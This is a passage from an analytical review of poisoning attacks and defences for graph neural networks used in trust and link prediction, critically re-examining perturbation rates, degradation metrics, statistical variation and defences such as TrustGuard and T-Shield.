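where $A$ is the number of accounts the attacker has to control, $c_a$ is the cost of each account, and $c_+$ and $c_-$ are the costs of adding and removing an edge. The perturbation rate treats accounts as free and assumes that removing an edge costs as much as adding one. On a trust platform, neither is likely, since removing other people's ratings is much harder than posting new ones.

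The number of accounts an attacker needs depends on how the false edges are distributed among them. At a 30% perturbation rate on Bitcoin-OTC, T-Spear adds 180 false ratings to each batch of 600. One run of its assignment algorithm lets each user start at most one false edge, so if one run is enough, the attacker needs 180 accounts that were active in the previous batch, a period of about a month of trading. For the next batch, the attacker again needs 180 recently active accounts, possibly different ones. A ring of 100 colluding accounts could post the same total of 10,677 false ratings if each account rated about 107 victims.

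Concentrating the false links changes their effect on each victim without changing the perturbation rate. On Epinions, a 5% rate gives the attacker 15,557 false links, which is fewer than two per user if they are spread evenly. If the attacker directs them all at 100 people, each receives about 156, compared with an average of 34 genuine links, and the victims would be easy to spot.

An attacker can also spread the budget unevenly over time. *Exploiting Temporal Importance for Adversarial Attacks on Dynamic Graphs* (Budi and Amagasa) proposes an attack on snapshot-based models that prioritizes earlier snapshots. T-Spear, by contrast, adds false edges at the same rate throughout the history.

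A carefully chosen edge can do more harm than a random one. When Lee and colleagues attacked TGN on MOOC, T-Spear at a 10% perturbation rate did about as much damage as random edges at 30%. On Wikipedia, interpolating between the published scores suggests that T-Spear would need a rate of about 17% to match random edges at 30%. So one T-Spear edge did about as much damage as three random ones on MOOC and a little under two on Wikipedia. But T-Spear takes more work, because the attacker has to collect the data and train a surrogate model.

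### How large a realistic attack might be

Wang and colleagues tested CAT at rates of up to 20%, while the main results for T-Spear and LoReTTA are at 30%. The prevalence of real fraud gives some idea of whether such rates are plausible. Wang and colleagues cite the finding that about 16% of Yelp's restaurant ratings are dishonest and a report that 10% of Twitter users are fake.

The Yelp figure is a share of all ratings, so it has to be converted before it can be compared with a perturbation rate. If 16 ratings in 100 are dishonest, there are 16 dishonest ratings for every 84 genuine ones, a perturbation rate of 19%. This is close to the highest rate in the CAT experiments.

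The Twitter figure is based on users, so the corresponding perturbation rate depends on how many edges the fake users create. The rate is 11% if each creates as many edges as a real user, and 33% if each creates three times as many.

These figures support testing at 20%, but they don't show that a single attacker could reach that rate. Yelp's dishonest ratings presumably come from many businesses acting separately, each trying to improve its own standing or damage a competitor's. T-Spear assumes one attacker who coordinates every false edge to harm the model. A platform's total fraud is therefore a better guide for testing random or trust-oriented attacks than for testing T-Spear.

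The reports also suggest that the "clean" data in these experiments may already contain false edges. If 16% of the original ratings were dishonest, an attack at 5% would raise the dishonest share only to 20%, and the researchers would measure the effect of additional fraud rather than all fraud.

Whether one attacker could reach a given rate depends mainly on the size of the platform, because a fixed number of false edges is a smaller share of a larger network. Bitcoin-OTC collected its 35,592 ratings over about five years, so an attack at 5% would take roughly one false rating a day, and an attack at 30% about six. A small group with enough accounts could manage six a day. The Wikipedia dataset covers a single month, and an attack at 30% would take about 1,500 false edits a day on 1,000 pages.

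A rate of 5% therefore seems plausible for a determined group on a small marketplace. A rate of 30% on a busy site is better understood as a stress test.

### Structack's critical perturbation rate

Researchers can test how large an attack can be before it visibly changes the network, instead of fixing a rate in advance. Hussain and colleagues call this limit the critical perturbation rate. They ran each attack at 13 rates from 0.1% to 20% and compared the poisoned graph with the original on the distributions of node degrees and local clustering coefficients, which measure how many of a node's neighbours are linked to each other. The critical rate is the highest rate at which neither distribution changed significantly.

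They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

$$D=\max_x|F(x)-\tilde F(x)|$$

For degrees, $F(x)$ is the share of nodes with at most $x$ edges in the original graph, and $\tilde F(x)$ is the same share in the poisoned graph. The table gives the critical rates for several attacks, including PGD, a gradient-based attack that needs access to the victim model's parameters. The version of Structack in the table combines PageRank with Katz similarity.

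| Attack | Citeseer | Cora | Cora-ML | PolBlogs | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| DICE | 7.5% | 5% | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| Metattack | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0.4% | not available |
| PGD | 10% | 7.5% | 5% | 10% | 0.4% |
| Structack | 1% | 0.75% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Hussain and colleagues measured the damage from every attack at a rate of 5%. That does not exceed PGD's critical rate on the four smaller networks, but it is ten times Structack's critical rate on Cora-ML and 25 times its critical rate on PolBlogs. It is also well above Metattack's. The comparison at 5% therefore favours attacks that change the network conspicuously. Running each attack at its own critical rate would show how much damage it can do while passing the two tests.

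A short calculation explains Structack's low values. With a budget of $k$ edges, Structack links $2k$ different nodes from the edge of the network. If each of these nodes had one edge before the attack, it now has two, so the share of nodes with at most one edge falls by $2k/n$, where $n$ is the number of nodes. For two samples of size $n$, the test finds a significant difference at the 5% level when $D$ exceeds about $1.36\sqrt{2/n}$. Setting the two expressions equal gives

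$$k\approx 0.96\sqrt{n}$$

On Cora-ML, which has 2,810 nodes and 7,981 edges, this allows about 51 false edges, or 0.64%. The highest rate below 0.64% that Hussain and colleagues tested is 0.5%, which is the critical rate they found. The same calculation gives the published critical rate on all five networks for the versions of Structack that select nodes by degree.

The formula also shows a weakness of the measure, which is that the critical rate falls as networks get larger simply because a test with more data can detect smaller differences. The permitted number of false edges grows only with the square root of the number of nodes, while the total number of edges usually grows at least as fast as the number of nodes. If the formula held for the Epinions network in the CAT experiments, which has 9,163 users, a Structack-style attack would exceed the limit after about 92 false links, or 0.03%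 of the trust links.

An attack can pass the tests and still be detectable. LoReTTA is designed to keep each node's degree roughly unchanged, so it could pass the degree test even at a high perturbation rate while adding false edges that look suspicious when examined individually.

The tests also require a clean copy of the network, which a platform under attack may not have. Hussain and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is impractical for constantly changing networks because it ignores natural growth. They suggest using models of network growth or timestamped data instead. On Bitcoin-OTC, for example, researchers could measure how much the degree distribution normally changes from month to month, and call an attack noticeable only if it causes a larger change.

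## Maximum and mean degradation: how the damage is scored

The perturbation rate measures how much an attacker changes. To measure the damage, researchers train a model once on clean data and once on poisoned data, and compare its scores. They usually divide the difference by the clean score. If $s_0$ is the clean score and $s_p$ is the score at perturbation rate $p$, the relative drop is

$$d(p)=\frac{s_0-s_p}{s_0}$$

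For example, Medley's MRR for observed users on Epinions fell from 0.4762 on clean data to 0.4079 after colluding accounts added 20% more links. The relative drop is (0.4762 − 0.4079) / 0.4762, or 14.34%.

An experiment with several perturbation rates gives several drops. The maximum drop rate is the largest of them, and the mean degradation rate is their average:

$$D_{\max}=\max_{p\in P}d(p)\qquad\qquad D_{\text{mean}}=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}d(p)$$

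Here $P$ is the set of rates tested. Medley's drops at 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% were 4.41%, 8.29%, 12.75% and 14.34%, so its maximum drop is 14.34% and its mean drop is 9.95%.

An attacker who can add 20% more links can also add fewer, so the maximum describes the attacker's best choice among the rates tested. The mean is the expected damage if each of those rates is equally likely. That assumption is harder to justify, because researchers choose the rates for convenience. Both figures depend on which rates are tested. An extra test at 30% can raise the maximum but never lower it, while an extra test at 1% would probably lower the mean without changing the maximum.

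### What "MDR" stands for

The abbreviation MDR could refer to either the maximum or the mean degradation. Wang and colleagues use it in *CAT* for "Maximum Drop Rate", and Liao and colleagues also define it as the maximum relative drop from the clean MRR. Anyone who took it for a mean would overestimate Medley's average loss by 44%. The word "rate" can also mislead, because MDR is not a loss per unit of perturbation. "Mean degradation rate" does not seem to be an established term in GNN research, so anyone who uses it should give the formula.

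Lee and colleagues' "average performance degradation" for T-Spear is a different kind of mean, taken over 16 combinations of dataset and victim model at a single perturbation rate. Averaging the 16 relative drops reproduces their figure for random edges, 14.7%. The drops range from 0.6% (TGN on Bitcoin-OTC) to 42.6% (JODIE on Wikipedia), so the maximum is almost three times the mean. LoReTTA's headline figure is apparently a mean of maximum drops.

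Other papers vary the formula. *AdvSynGNN* (2026), which presents a GNN meant to withstand noisy graphs, reverses the sign, so a loss appears as a negative number such as −7.95%. Its "maximum observed drop" is the largest drop across several kinds of change to the graph, such as deleting 10% of the edges or adding 5%. In *Community detection robustness of graph neural networks* (2025), the "average drop" is the average absolute change in the score from one perturbation step to the next, so only the first step is compared with the clean score.

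### Medley, TrustGuard and CAT on Epinions

The Epinions experiment in *CAT* is the main comparison of trust-prediction models under both classes of attack. Wang and colleagues trained three models on the earliest 70% of the trust links, after either a colluding attack or T-Spear had added false links, and averaged the results of five runs. The tables give the MRR at each rate, the published maximum drop, and the mean drop calculated from the same scores.

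For observed users:

| Attack | Model | Clean | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | Max. drop | Mean drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colluding | Medley | 0.4762 | 0.4552 | 0.4367 | 0.4155 | 0.4079 | 14.34% | 9.95% |
| Colluding | TrustGuard | 0.4955 | 0.4831 | 0.4820 | 0.4565 | 0.4528 | 8.62% | 5.43% |
| Colluding | CAT | 0.6025 | 0.5968 | 0.6046 | 0.6144 | 0.6070 | 0.95% | −0.53% |
| T-Spear | Medley | 0.4762 | 0.4650 | 0.4576 | 0.4477 | 0.4393 | 7.75% | 5.00% |
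| T-Spear | TrustGuard | 0.4955 | 0.4813 | 0.4711 | 0.4664 | 0.4721 | 5.87% | 4.60% |
| T-Spear | CAT | 0.6025 | 0.5999 | 0.5869 | 0.5842 | 0.5821 | 3.39% | 2.36% |

For unobserved users:

| Attack | Model | Clean | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | Max. drop | Mean drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colluding | Medley | 0.1979 | 0.1894 | 0.1791 | 0.1756 | 0.1715 | 13.34% | 9.60% |
| Colluding | TrustGuard | 0.2571 | 0.2465 | 0.2431 | 0.2253 | 0.2250 | 12.49% | 8.61% |
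| Colluding | CAT | 0.4082 | 0.3988 | 0.3924 | 0.3911 | 0.3893 | 4.63% | 3.75% |
| T-Spear | Medley | 0.1979 | 0.1909 | 0.1890 | 0.1846 | 0.1737 | 12.23% | 6.75% |
| T-Spear | TrustGuard | 0.2571 | 0.2477 | 0.2296 | 0.2348 | 0.2289 | 10.97% | 8.50% |
| T-Spear | CAT | 0.4082 | 0.4022 | 0.4029 | 0.3918 | 0.3858 | 5.49% | 3.07% |

CAT had the highest MRR at every rate and the smallest drop by either summary. Even its lowest scores, 0.5821 for observed users and 0.3858 for unobserved ones, were well above the clean scores of the other two models. In this experiment, someone who only wanted the most accurate predictions would choose CAT with or without an attack.

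It is less clear how much of this is due to robustness. CAT also learns from product ratings, which neither attack altered, so false links make up a smaller share of its data. It passes messages over one hop, while Wang and colleagues set the other models to two hops, which lets a false link affect more users.

Dividing by the clean score also favours the model that starts higher. For unobserved users under T-Spear, CAT and Medley lost almost the same amount of MRR, up to 0.0224 and 0.0242 respectively, but their maximum drops are 5.49% and 12.23% because CAT's clean score was about twice Medley's. A very bad model can also have a small drop. If it ranked the candidates at random, it would score about the same with or without an attack, so its drop would be close to zero. A drop is therefore hard to interpret without the clean score.

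### When the maximum and the mean disagree

For unobserved users under T-Spear, the maximum makes TrustGuard look more robust than Medley, and the mean makes it look less robust. These are the eight scores behind the two summaries, with the relative drop in brackets:

| Model | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | Max. drop | Mean drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medley (clean 0.1979) | 0.1909 (3.5%) | 0.1890 (4.5%) | 0.1846 (6.7%) | 0.1737 (12.2%) | 12.23% | 6.75% |
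| TrustGuard (clean 0.2571) | 0.2477 (3.7%) | 0.2296 (10.7%) | 0.2348 (8.7%) | 0.2289 (11.0%) | 10.97% | 8.50% |

Medley lost a smaller share of its score than TrustGuard at the three lower rates and a larger share only at 20%. The maximum reflects only the 20% test. If Wang and colleagues had stopped at 15%, the maximum drops would have been 6.7% for Medley and 10.7% for TrustGuard, and Medley would have done better on both the maximum and the mean.

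TrustGuard's score at 10% looks odd because it is lower than its score at 15%. Replacing it with the midpoint of the two adjacent scores would reduce TrustGuard's mean drop to 7.4%, which is still larger than Medley's, so the reversal does not depend on that score alone.

Such irregular curves are common here. In four of the 12 series, the score rises at least once from one perturbation rate to the next, although Wang and colleagues describe all the models as declining as the rate increases. *Structured Learning on Mapper Representations* (2026), a paper on classifying data through simplified graphs, summarizes irregular curves by the slope of a fitted straight line. A line fitted to all five scores, including the clean one, falls by 0.55% of the clean score per percentage point of perturbation for Medley and 0.54% for TrustGuard, so the two models are practically tied on this third summary.

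Choosing the maximum or the mean can also change which attack looks worse. Wang and colleagues conclude that CAT is more robust against trust-oriented attacks than against GNN-oriented ones. For observed users, both measures support this. For unobserved users, the maximum drop was larger under T-Spear (5.49% against 4.63%), but the mean drop was larger under the colluding attack (3.75% against 3.07%). The colluding attack did more harm than T-Spear at 5%, 10% and 15%, but less at 20%.

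### Scores that rise under attack

When a model scores higher on poisoned data than on clean data, the relative drop is negative. For observed users under the colluding attack, CAT's drops were 0.95%, −0.35%, −1.98% and −0.75%. The published maximum of 0.95%, one of the paper's headline results, comes from the mildest attack. The mean is −0.53%, so CAT did slightly better on average with false links than without them. Counting every negative drop as zero would give a mean of 0.24%. Researchers can defend any of these three scores, but they need to state which one they used.

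The maximum drop can be negative. For example, CAT's average precision for observed users rose at all four rates of the colluding attack, so its published maximum drop in that measure is −0.09%.

The step-by-step average from the community-detection paper handles such cases badly because it counts increases in the score as damage. CAT's MRR moved by an average of 0.0077 per step under the colluding attack and 0.0051 under T-Spear. By that measure the colluding attack was more harmful, even though it left CAT above its clean score at three of the four rates.

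Small negative drops, meaning small rises in the score, need no special explanation. When Lee and colleagues added 10% random edges to UCI, TGN's MRR rose from 44.2 ± 0.4 to 44.5 ± 0.3 (on a scale of 0 to 100), which is within the variation between runs. CAT's rise of 1.98% at the 15% rate is larger, and Wang and colleagues looked for a cause.

### Whether the false links acted as data augmentation

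They suggest that the attack may have worked as data augmentation, which normally means adding artificial training examples to help a model generalise. The false links made the network better connected, and some resembled genuine ones.

CAT's design casts doubt on the first part of this. Because CAT passes messages over only one hop, a link between two separate parts of the network gives new information to the users at its ends but not to their other neighbors. The starting embeddings cannot spread the benefit further either, because they come from walks through products and categories that use no trust links. Medley and TrustGuard pass messages over two hops and should have gained more from a better-connected network, but they lost up to 14.34% and 8.62%, respectively.

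The timing doesn't fit well either. Wang and colleagues counted the disconnected parts only at the 15% rate, but as few as 98 links can join 100 parts into two, and a 5% attack adds at least 10,890. If those links had random endpoints among the 9,163 users, a separate group of two people would have less than a 1% chance of receiving none. Most of the joining would then have happened by 5%, where CAT's MRR fell. An attack concentrated on a few victims would leave more groups isolated, so counting the parts at each rate would be a useful check.

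The size of the gain is another problem. Wang and colleagues do not give the sizes of the disconnected parts, but if one contained nearly everybody and the other 99 were pairs, the pairs would make up about 2% of users. If they also accounted for 2% of the test links, the reciprocal rank of each of those links would have to rise by about 0.6 to lift the overall MRR by the observed 0.0119. This would roughly mean moving each link from far down the list to second place or better.

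The second part of the explanation, that some false links resembled genuine ones, could explain why an attack did little harm, but not why it led to an improvement. Also, the 25.68% figure measures the overlap between two similarity distributions, and a false link can join two similar users who would never trust each other.

There are at least three other possible causes. First, if Wang and colleagues drew the matching set of random unlinked pairs after the attack, 15% more links also meant 15% more examples of distrust, nearly all of them correct. Second, training stops after ten rounds without an improvement in average precision on the validation data, so the false links in those data may have changed when it stopped. Third, the clean score may have been a little low by chance.

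The other measures give some support to the third possibility, or at least to a cause that is not specific to collusion. At the 5% rate, T-Spear also raised CAT's average precision for observed users from 0.9383 to 0.9399, and its AUC from 0.9677 to 0.9695, which is higher than its AUC at any rate of the colluding attack. When Liao and colleagues repeated the colluding attack, CAT's MRR stayed below its clean value at every rate.

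So I would not treat the rise as an established effect. A direct test would be to add only the 98 or so links needed to join the disconnected parts, and compare the result with adding the same number of links inside the largest part. If connectivity is the cause, joining the parts should produce most of the rise.

### The same damage in MRR, AP and AUC

The size of a drop also depends on the measure. These are the published maximum drops for all three measures in the *CAT* experiment, in percent:

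| Users | Attack | Measure | Medley | TrustGuard | CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | Colluding | MRR | 14.34 | 8.62 | 0.95 |
| Observed | Colluding | AP | 3.70 | 2.62 | −0.09 |
| Observed | Colluding | AUC | 2.13 | 1.83 | 0.04 |
| Observed | T-Spear | MRR | 7.75 | 5.87 | 3.39 |
| Observed | T-Spear | AP | 1.50 | 1.18 | 0.61 |
| Observed | T-Spear | AUC | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| Unobserved | Colluding | MRR | 13.34 | 12.49 | 4.63 |
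| Unobserved | Colluding | AP | 6.26 | 1.65 | 0.69 |
| Unobserved | Colluding | AUC | 15.50 | 3.86 | 2.07 |
| Unobserved | T-Spear | MRR | 12.23 | 10.97 | 5.49 |
| Unobserved | T-Spear | AP | 2.61 | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| Unobserved | T-Spear | AUC | 5.42 | 1.31 | 0.74 |

For observed users under the colluding attack, the same trained Medley models show a degradation of 14.34% in MRR, 3.70% in AP and 2.13% in AUC. Alongside the AP and AUC results, Wang and colleagues write that all models suffered only minor drops in most cases, which they attribute to the constraints that keep the attacks unnoticeable. The same attacks look considerably stronger when measured by MRR.

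MRR usually falls most because it is sensitive to changes at the top of the ranking. A slip from first to second place halves a true link's reciprocal rank but lowers its contribution to AUC by only 1%. A slip from 20th to 40th place lowers the reciprocal rank only from 0.05 to 0.025, but the share of false candidates ranked below the true link falls from 81% to 61%. This may be why Medley's AUC for unobserved users fell by 15.50%, more than its MRR. Without poisoning, its MRR for these users was only 0.1979, so many of the true links were probably already some way down the list.

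A relative drop in AUC is also small partly because even random ranking gives 0.5. A model that lost all its ability to tell true links from false ones would show a drop of less than 50%. Researchers can correct for this by measuring the loss against what the model had achieved above chance:

$$d_{\text{chance}}(p)=\frac{s_0-s_p}{s_0-s_{\text{random}}}$$

Medley's AUC for unobserved users fell from 0.7806 to 0.6596, a loss of 15.50% of the clean score, or 43% of the part above chance (0.5). For observed users, the loss is 2.13% of the clean score, or 4.5% of the part above chance. Subtracting the chance score matters less for MRR, where chance is about 0.05. It changes nothing for the Matthews correlation coefficient, which Wang and colleagues used in *TrustGuard*, because random guessing scores about 0.

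The damage looks larger when measured by errors. Medley's AUC of 0.9440 for observed users means that it put 5.6% of the true-false pairs in the wrong order. The attack raised this to 7.6%, which is a 2.13% drop in AUC but a 36% increase in errors.

The choice of measure can also affect comparisons between models. For unobserved users under the colluding attack, Medley and TrustGuard had similar maximum drops in MRR (13.34% and 12.49%), but Medley's maximum drop in AUC was four times as large as TrustGuard's. The claim that CAT withstands trust-oriented attacks better than GNN-oriented ones also looks weaker. For unobserved users, CAT's maximum drops in AP and AUC were larger under the colluding attack, so only the maximum drop in MRR supports the claim for that group.

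### How much could be chance

Wang and colleagues report averages of five runs without standard deviations, so it is hard to tell which of these differences are real. Lee and colleagues do report the variation between runs, presumably as standard deviations. For TGN on clean data, it was ±0.5 points on Wikipedia and ±2.1 on MOOC, or 0.005 and 0.021 on the scale of the CAT scores. These figures come from a different model and different datasets, but they give an idea of how much Wang and colleagues' results might vary between runs.

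If an attack had no effect, random variation would push some scores up and others down, so the mean drop would be zero on average. The maximum drop would usually be positive because it uses only the lowest score. With four rates, its expected value would be about 1.03 standard deviations of the averaged score. Chance alone would, on average, produce CAT's maximum drop of 0.95% if its five-run averages had a standard deviation of about 0.0055. This is plausible, since dividing the variation in the T-Spear experiments by the square root of five gives 0.002 for Wikipedia and 0.009 for MOOC. Testing more rates would raise the expected maximum further, which penalises researchers who test thoroughly.

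The mean is not free of error either. If single runs have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and the researchers average $n$ runs at each of $m$ rates and on the clean data, the standard error of the mean drop is roughly

$$\text{SE}(D_{\text{mean}})\approx\frac{\sigma}{s_0}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(1+\frac{1}{m}\right)}$$

The 1 inside the bracket comes from the clean score, which is used to calculate every drop. If the clean score is too low by chance, all the drops are too small, and testing more rates does not correct this.

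With a $\sigma$ of 0.005, the mean drops of Medley and TrustGuard under T-Spear have standard errors of 1.3 and 1.0 percentage points. The means differ by 1.75 points, with a standard error of about 1.6. The maximum drops differ by only 1.26 points, and that difference would disappear if Medley's score at 20% were 0.0025 higher. So if the variation was similar to that of TGN on Wikipedia, neither the mean nor the maximum shows which model is more robust. Larger gaps, such as Medley's 14.34% against CAT's 0.95%, would still be clear with that much variation.

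Five runs can also understate the variation. The result of a colluding attack depends on which victims, accounts and dates the attacker draws, as well as on the random start of training. Wang and colleagues do not specify whether they drew new false links for each run. If all five runs used the same poisoned network, a standard deviation, even if reported, would measure only the variation from training.

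### What to report

The most useful thing researchers can publish is the complete set of scores, as Wang and colleagues did, because readers can then calculate whichever summary they prefer. A full account of a poisoning experiment would contain:

- the clean score and the score at every perturbation rate, each with its standard deviation and the number of runs
- the number of false edges at each rate, and the periods of the data that contain them
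- the formula behind any summary, including the rates, datasets and models it covers and how it treats negative drops
- the rate at which the maximum drop occurred
- one measure that depends on the top of the ranking and one that covers the whole list, with the score of a random ranking for each
- the result of adding the same number of random edges
- for attacks on particular people, how far the predicted trust in the victims fell.

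For the colluding attack on Medley, a summary might read, "MRR for observed users fell from 0.4762 to 0.4079 at a perturbation rate of 20%, the largest drop (14.34%); the mean drop over rates of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% was 9.95%." This is longer than "MDR 14.34%" but makes clear what the number is.

The most important omission from the *CAT* experiment is a control with random edges. In tests by Lee and colleagues, random edges did most of the damage that T-Spear did, so without this control the experiment cannot show whether CAT resists carefully chosen edges or only tolerates noise.

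Extra runs are most useful on the clean data, because every drop is measured against the clean score. With four rates and five runs each, increasing the clean runs from five to 20 would reduce the standard error of the mean drop by about 37%. Using the same random seeds for the clean and poisoned runs may reduce it further, because some of the variation then cancels out. Researchers who kept the results of their individual runs could report standard deviations without new experiments.

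## Defences, and whether robustness rankings survive retesting

The false edges in a poisoned network are not labelled, so a defence has to rely on an assumption about what they look like. TrustGuard relies on false ratings coming from users unlike the victim. T-Shield, which Lee and colleagues published with T-Spear, relies on a trained model assigning false edges a low probability. Both defences did well in their original tests, but an attacker who knows the assumption can try to create false edges that violate it.

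### TrustGuard's similarity-weighted average

TrustGuard replaces the plain average of a user's messages with a weighted one. For user $u$ and each neighbour $v$, it calculates the weight in four steps:

1. Measure the cosine similarity of their embeddings from the previous layer, $s_{uv}=\dfrac{h_u\cdot h_v}{\lVert h_u\rVert\,\lVert h_v\rVert}$.
2. Divide each similarity by the total for all of $u$'s neighbours, which turns it into a share.
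3. Set every share below a fixed threshold to zero.
4. Divide the remaining shares by their total, so that they add up to 1 again.

The model does this separately for the ratings a user has received and those they have given. In this invented example, three honest users and two colluders have rated Ana, and the threshold is 0.1:

| Rater | Rating | Similarity | Share | After pruning | Final weight |
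|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | +1 | 0.9 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.375 |
| Chloe | +1 | 0.8 | 0.296 | 0.296 | 0.333 |
| Dan | +1 | 0.7 | 0.259 | 0.259 | 0.292 |
| Colluder 1 | −1 | 0.2 | 0.074 | 0 | 0 |
| Colluder 2 | −1 | 0.1 | 0.037 | 0 | 0 |

A plain average of the ratings would be 0.2. The weighted average is 1, as if the colluders had never rated her.

Wang and colleagues base the method on the strong homophily of the Bitcoin networks and on a statistical test showing that trust was more common between similar users in the Epinions data. Their reported gains of 5% to 7% in MCC under attack come from this mechanism. Adding it to Guardian and GATrust also improved both models under collusive bad-mouthing and good-mouthing attacks.

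The weights don't depend on the rating itself, so an honest warning from a stranger loses influence just as a false one does. This can affect warnings from people a trader has cheated, since they may have little in common with that trader.

Lee and colleagues' test of a cruder similarity rule gives another reason for caution. The rule deletes an edge if the cosine similarity of its two endpoints is below a threshold (0.1 on Bitcoin-OTC). Across six poisoned versions of Bitcoin-OTC, TGN's MRR was on average 8.9% lower with this rule than with no defence. The result does not carry over directly to TrustGuard, because the task was to predict who would rate whom, not whether the rating would be positive. But it shows that dissimilar users on this network have many genuine dealings that a model needs to learn from.

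### T-Shield's edge filter and smoothing

T-Shield filters the edges used to train a continuous-time model such as TGN. At each stage of training, the model's classifier scores every edge, and T-Shield leaves out those that score below a threshold $\tau$. The scores are unreliable early in training, so $\tau$ starts low and rises along a cosine curve, from 0.6 to 0.9 on Wikipedia.

The second part of T-Shield, temporal smoothing, penalises sudden changes in a user's embedding. It adds this term to the training loss:

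$$L_{\text{tmp}}=-\sum_{(u,v,t)}\ \sum_{i\in\{u,v\}}e^{-\theta(t-t_i^-)}\,\text{sim}\big(h_i(t),h_i(t_i^-)\big)$$

Here $t_i^-$ is the time of user $i$'s previous interaction, and sim is cosine similarity. The term is lowest when the embedding points in the same direction as before. The exponential reduces the penalty for users who have been away for a while, since they may really have changed. The term assumes that genuine users change gradually, so an abrupt jump probably comes from a false edge that the filter missed.

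The table gives TGN's MRR (times 100) with 30% false edges, with and without T-Shield:

| Dataset | Clean, no defence | Random, no defence | Random, T-Shield | T-Spear, no defence | T-Spear, T-Shield | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 80.5 | 66.0 | 76.5 | 60.0 | 76.1 | 0.6 to 0.9 |
| MOOC | 61.8 | 55.4 | 58.4 | 48.2 | 53.9 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| UCI | 44.2 | 42.5 | 44.6 | 41.6 | 45.4 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
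| Bitcoin-OTC | 48.3 | 48.0 | 48.0 | 45.2 | 47.2 | 0.0 to 0.1 |

The gain of "up to 11.2%" under T-Spear reported in the abstract is an average over three datasets and three perturbation rates. The largest single gain, on Wikipedia at 30%, was 27%. On Bitcoin-OTC, the average gain over both attacks was 1.9%, partly because the attacks had done little damage there. The thresholds chosen for Bitcoin-OTC also nearly disable the filter, so these results are weak evidence of how well filtering would protect a trust network.

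Nearly all of the benefit came from the filter. Smoothing raised the average gain under T-Spear only from 11.0% to 11.2%. One possible reason is that Lee and colleagues set the constant $\theta$ to 0.01. If time is in seconds, as in the datasets, two interactions ten minutes apart get only 0.25% of the full weight ($e^{-6}$), and two a day apart get practically none.

On UCI, TGN with T-Shield scored higher on poisoned data than undefended TGN did on clean data, even though the filter could barely find the false edges. It ranked a randomly chosen false edge as more suspicious than a genuine one 62% of the time under T-Spear and 53% of the time when the false edges were random, where guessing would give 50%. On Wikipedia, the figure was about 86% under T-Spear. The gain on UCI therefore probably came mostly from something other than removing false edges. For example, leaving out unpredictable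 genuine messages might help TGN with or without an attack. A clean score for the defended model would show whether it does, but the paper gives clean scores only for TGN without a defence.

The researchers also tuned the thresholds on validation data poisoned with the same two attacks they used in the final test. The validation score covered only the edges that survived the filter. A stricter filter excludes the hardest edges from that score, so this procedure may have favoured high thresholds. The final scores avoid this problem because they cover all the genuine test edges.

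### LoReTTA against four defences

Pal and colleagues tested four defences of TGN against LoReTTA, the attack that both deletes and inserts edges: T-Shield, T-Shield's filter alone, the cosine filter and SVD. SVD approximates the adjacency matrix by its strongest overall patterns and gives edges that fit those patterns badly less influence in training. The table shows MRR at a perturbation rate of 30% for three variants of the attack. T-Shield's filter alone performed almost the same as the full T-Shield.

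| Dataset | LoReTTA variant | No defence | SVD | Cosine filter | T-Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Degree | 66.2 | 41.0 | 27.6 | 10.3 |
| Wikipedia | Cosine drift | 54.1 | 46.0 | 17.9 | 9.6 |
| Wikipedia | TER | 67.5 | 48.0 | 32.1 | 11.4 |
| UCI | Degree | 17.5 | 34.0 | 8.1 | 6.0 |
| UCI | Cosine drift | 15.4 | 34.3 | 7.6 | 6.1 |
| UCI | TER | 15.5 | 34.5 | 7.4 | 6.0 |

The paper presents these results as evidence that LoReTTA withstands the best available defences. It compares them with clean scores of 80.5 for Wikipedia and 44.2 for UCI, repeated for all four defences. But both are scores of TGN without any defence. The gap between this clean score $s_0$ and a defended model's score under attack, $s_p^{\text{def}}$, combines two effects:

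$$s_0-s_p^{\text{def}}=\underbrace{\big(s_0-s_0^{\text{def}}\big)}_{\text{cost of the defence}}+\underbrace{\big(s_0^{\text{def}}-s_p^{\text{def}}\big)}_{\text{effect of the attack}}$$

The defended model's score on clean data, $s_0^{\text{def}}$, is missing, so we can't tell how large each effect is. Comparison with the undefended model suggests that the first effect, or a similar one, is large. On Wikipedia, the degree variant alone lowered MRR by 14 points, and adding T-Shield lowered it by another 56. On UCI, T-Shield lowered MRR to about 6, which is close to random guessing if the test used 100 random alternatives, as in the T-Spear experiments.

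Pal and colleagues explain that the filters delete genuine edges by mistake, since only about 30% of the edges the filters removed were false. LoReTTA's procedure implies that it replaced 30% of the training edges with false ones. If so, about 30% of edges removed at random would also be false. On Wikipedia, 31% to 34% of the edges T-Shield removed were false, so its filter was hardly better than chance.

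Mistaken deletions can hardly explain such low scores unless the filter removed most of the data, since deleting 30% of Wikipedia's edges, chosen by degree, left TGN at 50.5. A feedback loop might have removed most of the training edges. When T-Shield leaves out a genuine edge, the model loses an example of a real interaction but is still trained on random pairs as negative examples. It may then score similar edges lower, pushing more of them below the threshold. A poorly matched threshold or an implementation fault could have the same result, and the paper does not report its thresholds.

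In the original experiments, T-Shield reached 77.3 on Wikipedia with 10% random edges, so it does not always ruin a model. Running the four defended models on clean data would show whether the attack contributed to the collapse in the LoReTTA experiments. Without that test, the T-Shield results are weak evidence of LoReTTA's strength.

The SVD results are more informative. On UCI, SVD roughly doubled TGN's score and recovered 62% to 66% of the loss, depending on the variant. This may be because LoReTTA inserts edges only between pairs that have never interacted, many of which presumably fit the network's overall patterns badly. On Wikipedia, SVD lowered the score, as it had in the T-Spear experiments with 10% random edges (65.3 against 73.2 without a defence). A likely reason is again that the defence itself reduces performance.

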